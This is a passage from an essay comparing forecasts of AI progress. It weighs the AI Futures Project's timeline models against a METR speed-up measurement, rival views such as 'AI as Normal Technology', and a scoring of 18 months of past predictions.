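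A problem with this method is that it treats the measurement as certain, because it discards every future that doesn't match. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such a fast present, with a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, at under 4%. A surprise like that can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose the chance beforehand was 4%, and METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speed-up is real is then 0.04 × 0.6/(0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1), which is 20%. If METR would wrongly report such a result only 1% of the time, the chance is 71%.

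Lifland and colleagues don't rely on the filtered model alone. They have good reason to distrust their earlier 4%, because the model failed to predict the acceleration. They offer several possible explanations for this error. Others underestimated the acceleration too. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

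The project's dates have moved in both directions. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026) explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December 2025 model put highly automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. These dates were about four years later than before, partly because the model allowed for shortages of power, chips and data centres. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is sensible to revise forecasts as evidence comes in, but new evidence can still move these dates by years, so a forecast that names a particular month is less precise than it sounds.

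### Different forecasts of different things

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months unless governments stepped in, according to the Russian article on Google's report.

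Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to disagree with all of them, since they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. But they are mainly forecasting what will happen outside the laboratory, rather than what AI will be able to do inside it, which is the AI Futures Project's main subject. An AI researcher better than any human could arrive in 2027, and hospitals could still take ten years to reorganise to use its discoveries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work.

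The views do conflict over AI research itself. A laboratory is an organisation too, and one that depended on committees, budgets and human reviewers would slow the loop. AI companies have unusually few such obstacles, because they build the tool, use it themselves and profit directly from any improvement. At Google, the share of code handed over to agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9% in five months, which is fast for a large company but suggests that the process is gradual even there.

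Chollet's view is that civilisation, rather than any single system, makes the improvements. A forecast could account for this in the same way, by treating part of research as work that doesn't speed up when AI does. If that part were 10% of the work, an unlimited explosion would be impossible, but ten years of research could still happen in one. The AI Futures Project and its critics could therefore agree about the present but disagree about 2028 if they differ on how large that part is.

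### How past forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other subjects) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd is more bullish than most, but even he predicted that AI would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

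Forecasts that assumed steep trends would continue did well over this period, while those that assumed the trends would soon flatten did badly, but larger predictions weren't always more accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they revised in July to about 75%. By November, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI itself was five months ahead of the same scenario. A forecast can therefore overestimate inputs and test scores while underestimating feedback.

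Eighteen months is a short record, and it contains fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Better reasoning models helped to raise benchmark scores, made programming agents useful and brought in revenue, so a forecaster who was right about those models would have done well on all three. When progress is fast, forecasters who habitually guess high also do well, whatever their reasons.

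The size of a forecasting error can also mislead. When scores on a test rise from about a third to nearly 100% within a year, a forecast of 32% for a score that turns out to be 94% is only about a year behind, even though it looks like a complete failure.

The record is least informative about the feedback that now matters most in the forecasts. AI was assisting researchers for most of the 18 months, and the predictions that came true were mainly about revenue and tasks with clear answers. They barely tested whether λ is larger than β, whether experiments will become the bottleneck, or whether a model can develop better research taste than the people it learned from. Another two good years might not settle whether λ is larger than β either. In the example with β = 0.5, software improves 32-fold in 26 months if its growth is heading for infinity, and about 20-fold if it doubles at a steady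 rate. Forecasters' current estimates of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that.
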